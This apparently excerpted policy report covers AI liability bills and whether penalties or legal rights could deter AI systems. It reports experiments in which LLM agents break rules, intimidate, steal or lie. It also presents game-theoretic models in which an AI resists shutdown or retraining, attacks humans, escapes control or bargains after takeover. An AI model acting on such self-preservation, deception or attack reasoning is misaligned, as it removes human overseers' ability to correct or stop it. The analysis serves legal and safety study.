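| SAFE AI Act | Developers whose models take unintended actions against third parties | The developer's assets, unless Congress adds insurance or a cap | Discussion draft |

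SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, would give developers the most protection. A developer would not be liable for a "critical harm" that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, as long as it had published a safety protocol and a report on the model. A critical harm means death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1bn of property damage. The harm must result from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model acting on its own in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

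OpenAI supported Illinois's SB 3444, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026). A developer could argue, as the nuclear industry did, that it needs a limit on its liability to attract investors. But Price-Anderson makes more than $16bn available to victims in exchange for its cap, while SB 3444 creates no fund and requires no insurance.

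Under the bill's threshold, a negligent developer could owe $900m for a disaster that did $900m of damage, but nothing for one that did $1bn. The bill requires a developer to follow its safety protocol before releasing a model, but does not make the protection depend on following it afterwards. According to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), the Senate sent the bill back to its Assignments Committee on May 22.

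The Illinois General Assembly's SB 3261, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, would regulate large AI developers and leave existing rights to sue unchanged. It would require them to publish and follow a safety plan, hire an outside auditor every year and report serious incidents within 15 days. It would also ban them from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable catastrophic risk. The attorney general could seek fines of up to $1m per violation. If detection were certain, a $1m fine would match the expected harm from only a one-in-1,000 chance of a $1bn disaster.

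In May the Senate extended the bill's committee deadline to May 22, according to FastDemocracy's *SB 3261* (2026). Both bills will lapse if the current General Assembly does not pass them before it ends in January 2027.

Illinois enacted a third bill, SB 315, instead. Large developers must publish safety frameworks and file reports on new models from January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). They must also undergo annual outside audits, and the fines are $1m for a first violation and up to $3m for later ones, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. Victims cannot sue under the law, and CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports that legislators added wording to make clear that it creates no civil liability.

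Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on October 7 to clarify when developers are liable for harm caused by their AI agents. The bill would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

The SAFE AI Act, which has one Republican backer, goes beyond liability. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that it would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast models' capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, so supporters of either draft will almost certainly have to introduce it in the next Congress.

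The Future of Life Institute (2026), a group that campaigns on AI risk, has written a model state bill that takes the opposite approach to SB 3444. Frontier developers would be strictly liable for all catastrophic harm that their models cause, and could not argue in defense that a model had acted on its own. Victims would not have to prove that the model was defective. If conduct like the 2026 break-ins caused a catastrophe, the bill would remove much of the legal uncertainty that surrounds those break-ins. But it would still need a pool, compulsory insurance or a government fee to cover disasters too large for one developer to pay for.

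## When the party to be deterred is an AI system

Insurance pools, government fees and liability bills put pressure on the companies that build AI systems. Legal scholars have also asked whether a threat could deter the system itself. *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities* (Hallevy, 2010) sets out three ways to assign guilt for a crime that an AI system carries out. A court could convict a person who used the system as a tool, a person who should have foreseen the crime as a natural result of their conduct, or the system itself.

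### What a threat needs from its target

A threat of punishment can deter only a target that has something to lose, can foresee losing it, will still exist when the punishment comes, and cannot escape the enforcer. A company such as Boeing meets these conditions, but current AI systems mostly do not.

The law treats an AI system as its developer's property, so the system owns nothing and the developer may take whatever it earns. Idaho and Utah have passed laws that rule out legal personhood for AI. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, points out that AI agents do not by default value money or freedom, so it is unclear how a fine or a prison term would deter them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, observe that giving an AI property rights amounts to choosing its reward function, the measure of success it pursues. A developer who could reliably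 make a system value its bank balance could instead make it avoid the harm in the first place.

A language model can read and reason about a penalty, so it can foresee a loss to some extent. But it does not usually learn from its mistakes while in use, because its weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) stay fixed. A penalty can affect the model's next decision only through its instructions, its stored memory or further training.

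A model can also run as thousands of copies at once, and deleting the copy that broke the law leaves the others running. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) suggests treating copies that share the same goals and can coordinate as a single decision-maker. On that view, a court would have to act against all of them, including those doing useful work. The system may also be gone before a court can act. A developer that replaced its model every six months would have done so three times in the time prosecutors took to charge Boeing. If the developer had retrained the model instead, the court might be punishing a system that no longer had the goals behind the offence.

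People can still switch off today's AI systems, but Kolt notes that this may be very disruptive where important work depends on them. Officials faced a similar problem when deciding whether to prosecute HSBC. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) adds that companies may resist building sanctions into their systems if doing so would cost them business, and that people may become unable to disable systems more capable than themselves.

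### An injurer with no assets

Shavell's injurer minimises x + p(x)y, the cost of care plus the expected loss of its own assets. An AI system with no assets has y = 0, so it would minimise this sum by taking no care. The risk of an accident at the chemical plant would stay at 10%. Higher damages, better detection or a negligence rule would not change this, and the system would take part in any activity that brought it the slightest gain.

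Assets in this model need not be money. A system that pursues a goal might lose the ability to pursue it if its developer shut it down. But the threat of a shutdown deters the system only to the extent that it would otherwise keep running. If continuing to run is worth 100 to the system, and it has a 90% chance of being shut down soon however it behaves, it stands to lose an expected value of only 10. If a shutdown is certain, the threat doesn't deter it at all, just as the threat of more punishment doesn't deter someone who already faces the maximum sentence.

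The prediction that a system with no assets will take no care assumes that taking care requires the system to give something up and that causing harm does not set back its goals. A model trained to avoid harm may take care without any threat. If it has no assets, threatening it with damages would add nothing to that training.

### Experiments with fines and punishment

*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested twelve language models as purchasing assistants at a simulated company. The instructions told each model to watch costs and described an environmental rule that required certified suppliers for purchases above $1,000. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 for an order that an uncertified one would fill for $2,800. Some versions also mentioned a fine and the odds of an audit. The researchers ran each version 25 times per model, so each result has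 a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way.

When the instructions stated the rule as a command and mentioned no fine, ten of the twelve models complied every time. When the researchers added a $2,400 fine with an "unlikely" audit, five models still complied every time, but compliance fell from 100% to 34% for Google's Gemini 3 Flash and from 100% to 48% for its Gemma 4 31B. With a $7,200 fine and a "likely" audit, Gemini 3 Flash's compliance returned to 100%.

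Breaking the rule saved $2,400, so the small fine cost less on average than complying. If "unlikely" means a 10% chance, the fine would have to exceed $24,000 to make compliance cheaper. Okamoto and colleagues compare the result to a study of daycare centres, in which more parents picked up their children late after the centres introduced a fine. In both cases, the fine seems to have become a price for breaking the rule.

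The fine would have fallen on the company. The model had nothing of its own at stake and had been instructed to save money. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a penalty on a company can influence its AI agent, if the agent knows about it, than that the agent itself was deterred. Other information in the prompt could have an even larger effect. In a version with softer wording and the small fine, news that a regulator had fined another company raised the compliance of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast from 8% to 92%. In the same version, mentioning an urgent deadline cut every model's compliance to 9% or less.

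Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, tested punishment of the agents themselves. Ten agents, all running a Grok model, lived in a simulated town where they could work, vote, intimidate, punch and steal. An act of intimidation gained the offender 80 points of influence, which affected its pay, while a proven report took away 210. In the main test of punishment, one agent committed 233 of the 272 crimes and received 54 of the 57 sanctions. The median time between a sanction and the same agent's next crime was one hour of game time.

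That agent's profile included the instruction to "manufacture productive conflict", so its persistence looks more like obedience to a prompt than indifference to punishment. The agents also reported only about a third of crimes, so even with near-certain proof, the expected penalty for intimidation was about 69 points, less than the 80 gained. The expected penalty would have exceeded the gain only if they had reported more than 38% of crimes.

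The other nine agents may have responded to punishment. In an earlier test, they committed 39 crimes when nobody enforced the rules, 18 when witnesses could prove a report, and 9 when a signed record of every action could prove it. The numbers are small, the runs varied widely, and total crime rose because the main offender committed more. Blocking crimes worked far better than punishing them. In 18 runs, software blocked all 341 attempts before they took effect. The researchers had helped design that software, though they registered their plans before the main runs and published the data.

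Three other experiments give a mixed picture:

- *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) used a game in which four players each decide how many of their 20 tokens to put in a shared pot. When people could punish one another, final-round contributions rose by about 12 tokens. Among AI agents they fell slightly, by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens, depending on the size of the model.
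- In *Law in Silico* (2025), the model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct played the residents of several countries, and simulated crime fell as the stated punishment became harsher. The model was imitating people, so this may show only what it had learned about human behavior.
- *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) studied AI sellers that lost reputation when too many customers complained. A seller with instructions to lie only as much as the rule tolerated lied far more than that and lost its reputation, which suggests that it could not judge the penalty accurately.

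None of these experiments cleanly separates deterrence from following instructions. A better test would let an agent keep its earnings from one task to the next, let it learn about penalties from experience, and vary the fine and the chance of detection separately.

### Keeping liability on people and companies

The simplest response is to hold developers and users liable instead of the AI system. A company has money, usually outlasts its models and decides how to train, test and deploy them. The purchasing experiment suggests that a company can pass its own incentives on to its agents.

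Opponents of AI legal personhood warn that it could protect the people behind a system from liability. Suppose a trading firm sets up a risky AI agent as a legal person, gives it $1m and collects the profits. If the agent does $50m of damage, the victims can collect only $1m unless a court makes the firm pay. New York taxi owners limited their losses in much the same way.

Governments have created such a shield too, perhaps without intending to. Several set up the International Tin Council to support the price of tin, and the Council became insolvent in 1985. English courts ruled that its creditors could not collect from the member governments, because the debts belonged to the Council.

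The main difficulty with relying on human liability is that there may be no guilty human. *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (Abbott and Sarch, 2019) describes cases in which an AI system does something that would be a crime if a person did it, but no court could identify anyone behind the system who had committed a crime. For example, many people may have contributed to the system without any of them foreseeing what it would do.

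Strict liability, backed by compulsory insurance, can cover many of these cases. It does not cover a system that keeps running after its owner has abandoned it or disappeared, unless someone has already put money aside.

### Punishing the system itself

Abbott and Sarch consider convicting the AI system in cases where no human is criminally responsible. They find the idea coherent, since courts already convict companies, which do not have minds in the ordinary sense. But they conclude that the drawbacks and the necessary changes to the law would be too great. They prefer modest changes to the criminal laws that apply to people, perhaps with broader civil liability.

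Punishing a system that has nothing to lose could still deter its owner. Destroying a model worth $1bn to its developer would cost the developer as much as a $1bn fine. But a fine would leave the model in use and transfer the money to someone else. Destroying the model makes more sense when the developer cannot pay or the model is too dangerous to keep.

Incapacitation is a stronger reason to act against the system. A developer can change or stop every copy of a model under its control at once by retraining or withdrawing it. But this does not require a conviction, since a regulator with the necessary powers could order either step without treating the model as a legal person.

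### Building systems that obey the law

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes designing AI agents to obey human laws. O'Keefe's earlier essay, *Law-Following AI 1*, described a system that would rigorously comply with a defined set of laws as if they applied to it as they do to a person, even if its user wanted it to break them. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) explains that the law would place duties on agents without giving them all the rights of legal persons.

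*Superintelligence and Law* connects this approach with the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who argued that law involves obligations that people accept, not just sanctions. A system designed to treat the law as an obligation would not need property or a fear of punishment to comply. Copying the system would not weaken its compliance either, since each copy would start with the same disposition.

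Developers may not be able to build such a system reliably, a possibility Hernandez Delgado also examines. In the purchasing experiment, Okamoto and colleagues told the models to follow all applicable laws "regardless of user request". Even with this instruction, only Qwen 3.5 Flash complied every time under deadline pressure with the small fine, and four of the twelve models still complied 4% of the time or less.

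Those models received the rule in a prompt, and training them to follow it might make their compliance more robust. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that governments should verify that agents will obey the law before trusting them with official power. Testing could find many failures, but it could not cover every situation an agent might meet.

A reader of *Law-Following AI 1* raised a different objection, that developers should train AI systems to do what people want, since such systems would follow any law that was clearly a good idea. O'Keefe replied that most people would rather live among agents that scrupulously followed the law than among agents that ignored it, and that a system need not follow every law. That reply is persuasive when people disagree about what they want. But developers would still need a reason to build agents that refuse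 profitable illegal instructions, so training AI systems to follow the law does not replace liability for companies.

### Giving AI systems property and contracts

Salib and Goldstein would instead give AI systems something to lose. They propose granting them the legal rights to make contracts, own property and sue over injuries, all of which companies already have. Their argument concerns how AI systems would behave, so it does not depend on whether the systems are conscious.

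They model a conflict between humans and AI systems that are about as capable as people and have different goals. Under current law, a company has good reason to shut down or retrain a system that does not serve the company's goals, and the system has reason to resist. Each side can attack or ignore the other. "Attack" covers anything that permanently stops the other side from pursuing its goals, including a shutdown, and "Ignore" means leaving it alone. Each cell lists the AI's payoff first and the humans' second.

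| Before rights | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AI ignores | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If humans leave the AI alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. If humans attack, it gets 1,000 by attacking too and nothing otherwise. Attacking is therefore better for the AI whatever humans do, and the same is true for humans. In this prisoner's dilemma, both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have gotten 3,000 each if neither had attacked.

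Salib and Goldstein conclude that threatening such a system with damages or criminal penalties adds no deterrence. With these numbers, a penalty that lowered the AI's payoff by more than 2,000 would make attacking the worse choice, but no court could impose it if the attack succeeded, and if the attack failed, humans would have disabled the AI anyway.

They also find that a right not to be deleted would be a fragile solution. Suppose humans make the AI work for them, keep 3,500, and leave it 1,500. The AI prefers that to the 1,000 it would get from a fight, and humans prefer it to the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AI alone. But if a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, there would be too little to share, because the AI would need more than 1,000 to obey and humans would need more than 3,000 to prefer this arrangement.

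Contracts can help because trade creates value. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time, and either side could sue if the other failed to deliver. In the model, each side gains 3 from every completed trade. After 1,667 trades, each has gained 5,001, more than it could get from a one-sided attack.

| After rights | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
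| AI trades | 0, 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

Each side now does best to trade if the other trades, but still does best to attack if the other attacks, so mutual fear could still start a conflict. The more future trade is worth, the less sure the AI needs to be that humans will trade too. If trade is worth 5,001 to each side, the AI does better by trading only if it is more than 99.9% sure. At 6,000 it needs to be more than 50% sure, and at 10,000 about 17% is enough. Salib and Goldstein expect the long-run gains to be enormous, and they argue that granting rights early would help persuade AI systems that humans intend to cooperate.

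Their calculation leaves out discounting, the practice of counting later gains as worth less than earlier ones. They say that including it would generally just require more trades, but if the discount is too large, no number of trades is enough. In this example, if each trade is worth 0.1% less than the one before, an endless series is worth only 3,000. The discount has to be below 0.06% per trade for the total to exceed 5,000. A system that expects its developer to replace it soon would have even less reason to wait for future gains.

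*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) reaches a similar condition using a different game, in which trust and cooperation can be stable if the AI would gain less from confrontation than from cooperation.

Property would also make ordinary penalties possible, because an AI with savings could lose them. Salib and Goldstein would set the penalty by how far a violation moved the AI towards power that humans could not control, even if it had done no harm yet. But the threat of losing modest savings would not be enough to deter large harms, just as it was not enough for the poorest firms at the chemical plant.

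*Against Coercion* (2026) proposes that an AI should have inalienable ownership of its weights and the computing resources it needs. This would protect the AI from arbitrary deletion but also stop courts from taking the assets that matter most to it.

The most serious objection to these rights is that an AI could use its wealth to buy computing power, political influence or weapons. Salib and Goldstein reply that the law could attach duties to the rights. It could ban AI systems from investing in weapons or improving their own abilities without human oversight, and require them to disclose information to regulators. They also argue that in the cases where rights matter, conflict would be almost certain without rights, so at worst rights would delay it. That argument depends on the first table being right. If people could keep such a system under control, or choose not to build it, giving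 it property could create a danger they would otherwise have avoided.

### If people can no longer stop the system

Liability has to influence a developer's decisions before its AI system escapes control. After that, the developer might still be able to pay damages but could not stop the harm. Punishing the system itself would fail as soon as people could no longer delete or retrain it.

The main attraction of designing an AI system to follow the law is that it might keep obeying when nobody could force it to. But in that situation, people would also be unable to correct any mistake in its training. A system with enough influence over legislators could also help rewrite the law and then faithfully obey the new version.

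Contracts could keep the peace even after an AI became better than people at every task because, as Salib and Goldstein point out, it could still gain from trading with them. If an hour of its time was worth $1,000 when spent on research, and a person would do an hour's worth of its maintenance work for $200, the AI would do better to pay the person. But it would lose that reason to trade if it had computing power to spare, or if it needed the energy that kept people alive.

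Even a peaceful bargain could leave people with very little. In one of Salib and Goldstein's examples, a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side would have an even chance of winning. Each side therefore expects 40% from fighting and would accept any larger share in peace. If the AI had a 95% chance of winning and the war would destroy only 2%, it would expect about 93% from fighting, so humans could keep at most about 7%.

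Salib and Goldstein accept that rights would make no difference to an AI system so powerful that people could neither harm nor benefit it. To postpone that situation, they suggest investing in defences that would ensure an AI still had much to lose by attacking. One example is an emergency system that could cripple the production of advanced AI chips, which the AI might need much more than people do.
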